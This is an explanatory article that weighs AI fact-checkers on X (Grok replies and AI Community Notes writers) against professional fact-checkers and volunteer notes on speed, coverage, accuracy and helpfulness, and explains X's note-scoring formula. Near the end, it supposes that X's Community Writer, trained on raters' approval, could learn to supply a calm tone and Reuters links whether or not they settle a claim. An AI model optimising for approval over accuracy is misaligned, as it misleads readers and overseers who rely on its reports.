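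Agreement of 59.3% gives a *p* of about 75%, so a system that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only about 75% of the time. Grok's agreement rate of 57.9% would correspond to an accuracy of about 73%, almost the same as the professionals' 75%.

Either assumption could be wrong. If two fact-checkers read the same misleading page, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. Grok could make that mistake too. Many posts also don't have one correct label. Whether a post with an accurate figure and a misleading caption is "true" or "mixed" depends partly on how the labels are defined, as with several of the benchmark verdicts.

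The two bots' disagreements suggest this second problem is common. In the first version of the study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on only 13.6%. On the remaining third, at least one bot chose a verdict in between. The opposite verdicts matter much more than the other results to a reader deciding whether to believe a post.

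Any accuracy figure for posts like these depends on whose labels count as correct. A score of 95% against a single fact-checker's labels would be suspicious, because another fact-checker would score far lower against the same labels. The posts might have been unusually easy, or the system might have found the fact-checker's published verdict. Adding a separate score for posts on which several fact-checkers all agree, as the RealTiCheck trial did, would be more informative.

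The comparison is also rather imprecise. With 188 posts, the margin of error on 57.9% is about seven points either way. The first version used 100 posts and found lower agreement for Grok (54.5%) and Perplexity (57.7%) than between fact-checkers (64.0%). Grok's shortfall was statistically significant in that version but nearly vanished in the later one. The two versions may not have tested quite the same thing, because the first scored replies the bots had posted on X and found that versions of Grok accessed through the API did better.

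Turning a chatbot's reply into a label adds some error. Two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren as true, false, mixed or declined, and they agreed on 84. When both saw a true or false verdict, they almost always agreed on which it was. They had difficulty deciding whether a hedged reply still counted as a true or false verdict.

### A fast answer that few people see

Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer a question in Wack and Warren's sample, but people usually ask long after a post has begun circulating. In Bobek and colleagues' data from 2025, Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, while requests for verification came a median of about six hours after the post appeared.

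Notes were slower still, with a median of 21 hours from a post to its first displayed note in the same data. In Wack and Warren's newer sample, 968 posts had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first Grok query in the sample. Only 55 of those posts had a displayed note before that query. Because the sample contains one query in ten, the actual first query was often even earlier.

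Notes make up for this by reaching many more people. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A displayed note appears under the post wherever people see it. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites earlier studies in which notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If views follow the same pattern, a note on a post with 100,000 views still appears in about 20,000 of them, while ten typical Grok replies get 440 views in total.

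But of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren examined, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% displayed one. Averaged over all posts of that size, including those without a note, notes would get only about 660 views per post. The comparison with Grok replies is rough, because some replies under popular posts must get far more than 44 views.

The 3.3% figure also understates how well notes cover false posts, since Grok judged about half of the posts true. Under its rules, X cannot display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts anyway, but nobody outside the programme saw them. Of the posts Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, which is still very low even if Grok was wrong about many of them.

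### How X decides which notes to show

The central part of X's rule works like this, in Laprevotte's description:

1. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. A program predicts each rating from a formula: predicted rating = a constant + the rater's generosity + the note's helpfulness + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's slant).
3. The program looks for the values that best fit the ratings people have actually given, and repeats this every hour. Nobody enters the raters' politics. The program infers a viewpoint for each rater from which notes they liked in the past.
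4. A note qualifies if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass some further tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones.
5. X holds the note back briefly and then displays it. The decision can still change until two weeks after somebody wrote the note.

The multiplication in the second step rewards agreement between opposing raters. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters don't, the program can explain the ratings by giving the note a left-leaning slant, which leaves little to count as helpfulness. If both sides like the note, slant can't explain the ratings, so the program has to give it a high helpfulness value.

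The program also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero. By Laprevotte's calculation, the effect is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings, each exactly what the program would expect from that rater for an unremarkable note. If real raters exceed expectations by an average of *s*, after allowing for slant, then a note with *k* ratings gets

helpfulness = *s* × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97)

In the invented example below, 90% of the raters found each note helpful. The program uses an expected rating of 0.4 for every rater, and places left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1.

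| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Helpfulness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.41 | Qualifies |
| B | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 0.09 | Not displayed |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.35 | Needs more ratings |

Note B would win any ordinary vote, but the raters' viewpoints explain nearly all of its support. Note C is as popular as note A on both sides and fails only because it has too few ratings. It has 20, and with the same mix of opinions it would need 36 to pass.

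Many real notes are in note C's position. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had passed all the main tests except the 0.40 threshold. About a third (178,783) would have reached the threshold if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. But 44% of the notes in this group that were at least six months old had received no ratings from established raters after their first day. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X displayed 91,670 of 857,256 proposed notes, or about 11%.

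Laprevotte proposes displaying a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of the same period, this rule added 35,945 notes, and the notes that both rules accepted appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters whom X had chosen at random liked the added notes about as much as the notes that only X's rule displayed. However, a few determined people could more easily get a note displayed. Five established accounts could promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under X's present rule.

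Neither rule checks whether a note is true. Requiring agreement between opponents is a sensible substitute, because a false note that favors one side will usually annoy the other. It protects less well against mistakes that annoy neither side, such as a wrong date for a video of a storm. It can also block a correct note on a divisive subject because one side won't accept it.

A proposed note can also do harm even if it is never approved. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note on an MSNBC clip of crowds at a protest in Boston. The draft, which only some users could see, wrongly stated that the video was from 2017. X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that has since disappeared.

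### A three-month trial of an AI note writer

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note, and wrote one if so. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for 6.9% because the search had not found enough evidence. The AI writer never saw other people's notes on the post.

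It published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes a larger share of "helpful" ratings than the human notes. In a version of the analysis that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

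The advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of this difference. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. By the formula above, a note with 51 ratings qualifies if its ratings exceed expectations by an average of 0.47, while a note with 22 ratings needs an average of 0.56.

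Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). A larger share of them would also have qualified (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The raw gap of five points is therefore a poor reason to think AI notes are worse, but the trial doesn't show that they would be displayed more often if they arrived at the same time as human notes.

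Some of the gap may also come from AI notes on posts that didn't need correcting. Raters who were less than fully satisfied with a note could choose reasons from a list, and they marked AI notes as "not needed" more often (36.6% against 25.7%). Li and Bakker attribute this to the AI writer taking jokes, satire and opinions literally, which can make a note unnecessary even when its facts are right.

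The other reasons raters gave come closest to measuring accuracy. Raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% versus 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance), but they were more likely to say AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them biased or speculative. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone, and there is no sign that they were more often right. Better sourcing is an improvement, but raters may be responding to a familiar source's name without opening the link, as people often did in the laboratory.

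AI and human writers cited different sources. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human notes, and the fact-checking site Snopes appeared in 3.9% and 0.7%, respectively. Human writers most often linked to other posts on X, and 2.6% of their notes cited Grok.

The AI notes' advantage was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, which many authoritative web pages cover. It was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. The AI writer had no reverse image search and no tool for detecting the hidden watermarks that some companies put in generated images, so it could do little more than look at a fake photograph and search for reports about it. An AI writer with those tools might do much better.

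### X's figures for its own writer

In September 2026, Miller, Baxter and colleagues on X's Community Notes team reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped to raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86.0%. The paper is the operator's description of its own product, and several of its figures concern an AI writer that the team built. The notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check much of what it reports.

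The 86% figure compares the four weeks before 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, with the four weeks before 20 September 2026. According to Laprevotte, X introduced a second scoring model in November 2025 that can display notes with fewer ratings, which would have raised the number of displayed notes even without AI writers. The news was also different in the second period, with American elections approaching.

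Miller and colleagues also report that in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. We can use this figure to roughly estimate what AI writers added. If none of those posts would otherwise have had a displayed note, and all the others would have, then for every 58 posts that would have had notes without AI writers, 100 did, an increase of 72%. If volunteers would have covered half of the AI-only posts, the increase was 27%.

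Miller and colleagues think that people saw the AI notes, found them good enough and wrote none of their own. That may be right, but people may have had other reasons to stop writing notes. Indicator, a news site, describes a study in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok could answer posts on X. In the three months afterwards, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. A projection from three months is weak evidence that Grok was the cause, but if automated answers do discourage volunteers, the 72% is too high.

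X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those on display. It has become much faster than the writer in Li and Bakker's trial. X now offers AI writers a larger stream of posts, which qualify with fewer signs of doubt from users, and a tenth of those posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Raters still have to respond before a note is displayed, and Laprevotte estimates that processing and X's deliberate hold add about 65 minutes.

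Bobek and colleagues found in the 2025 data that posts with more Grok queries were no more likely to get a helpful note, and suggested using the queries to find posts that needed attention. X now connects the two systems by counting replies such as "@grok is this true?" among the signals that put a post in front of AI writers.

In the Community Writer, a separate model compares a screenshot of the post with full-page screenshots of the pages that the draft note cites. If the note claims that a video is from an earlier event, one of those pages must show exactly the same video. This check gives the writer something close to a source guarantee for pictures, including old or mislabelled footage, but not for rumours in plain text.

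In most other respects, the program is designed to win raters' approval. Miller and colleagues trained one of its two writing models on notes that contributors had found helpful. Another model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. After publication, the program tracks each note's ratings and deletes notes that score poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time and partly explains how the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings. But if the first three raters dislike a correct note, the program may delete it before anyone else can rate it.

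Training a program on raters' approval produces accurate notes only as far as raters can recognise accuracy. If they reward a calm tone and a link to Reuters, the program will learn to supply both, whether or not the Reuters article settles the claim. Nothing in the paper shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect from ratings alone, because raters would still approve of the notes.

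A few AI accounts write a large share of Community Notes, which makes any fault they share more serious. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data up to March 2026, counts 27 enrolled AI accounts, and in May Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of all notes. The Community Writer alone produces two fifths of all proposed notes, so a blind spot in it affects far more notes than the few dozen affected by a volunteer's.

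### The missing measurement

All but one of these studies left out at least one of the four qualities.

| Study | Speed | Coverage | Accuracy | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | No | Number of requests | Agreement with fact-checkers | No |
| Bobek and colleagues | Replies and notes | Notes on queried posts | No | Status of notes |
| Wack and Warren | Replies and notes | Notes on queried posts | Agreement with a second AI system | Ratings of notes |
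| Li and Bakker | Order of notes | No | Raters' "incorrect" marks only | Ratings of notes |
| Miller and colleagues | Order of notes | Growth in displayed notes | No | Status of notes |
| Laprevotte | Hours until display | Share of notes displayed | No | Ratings, some from randomly chosen raters |

The accuracy column is the weakest, especially for notes. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. That result is reassuring, but those notes were written before Community Notes had AI writers, and they concern a subject on which good sources are easy to find.

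Because X publishes every note, researchers could run the same test on AI notes now. They could pick displayed notes at random, remove any sign of who wrote them, and have several fact-checkers examine each one without seeing its ratings. If 97% of human notes and 94% of AI notes are accurate, researchers would need about 750 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work for fact-checkers, and disagreements among them would increase the number of notes needed. But the difference would matter, because at those rates a displayed AI note would be twice as likely as a human one to contain a mistake.
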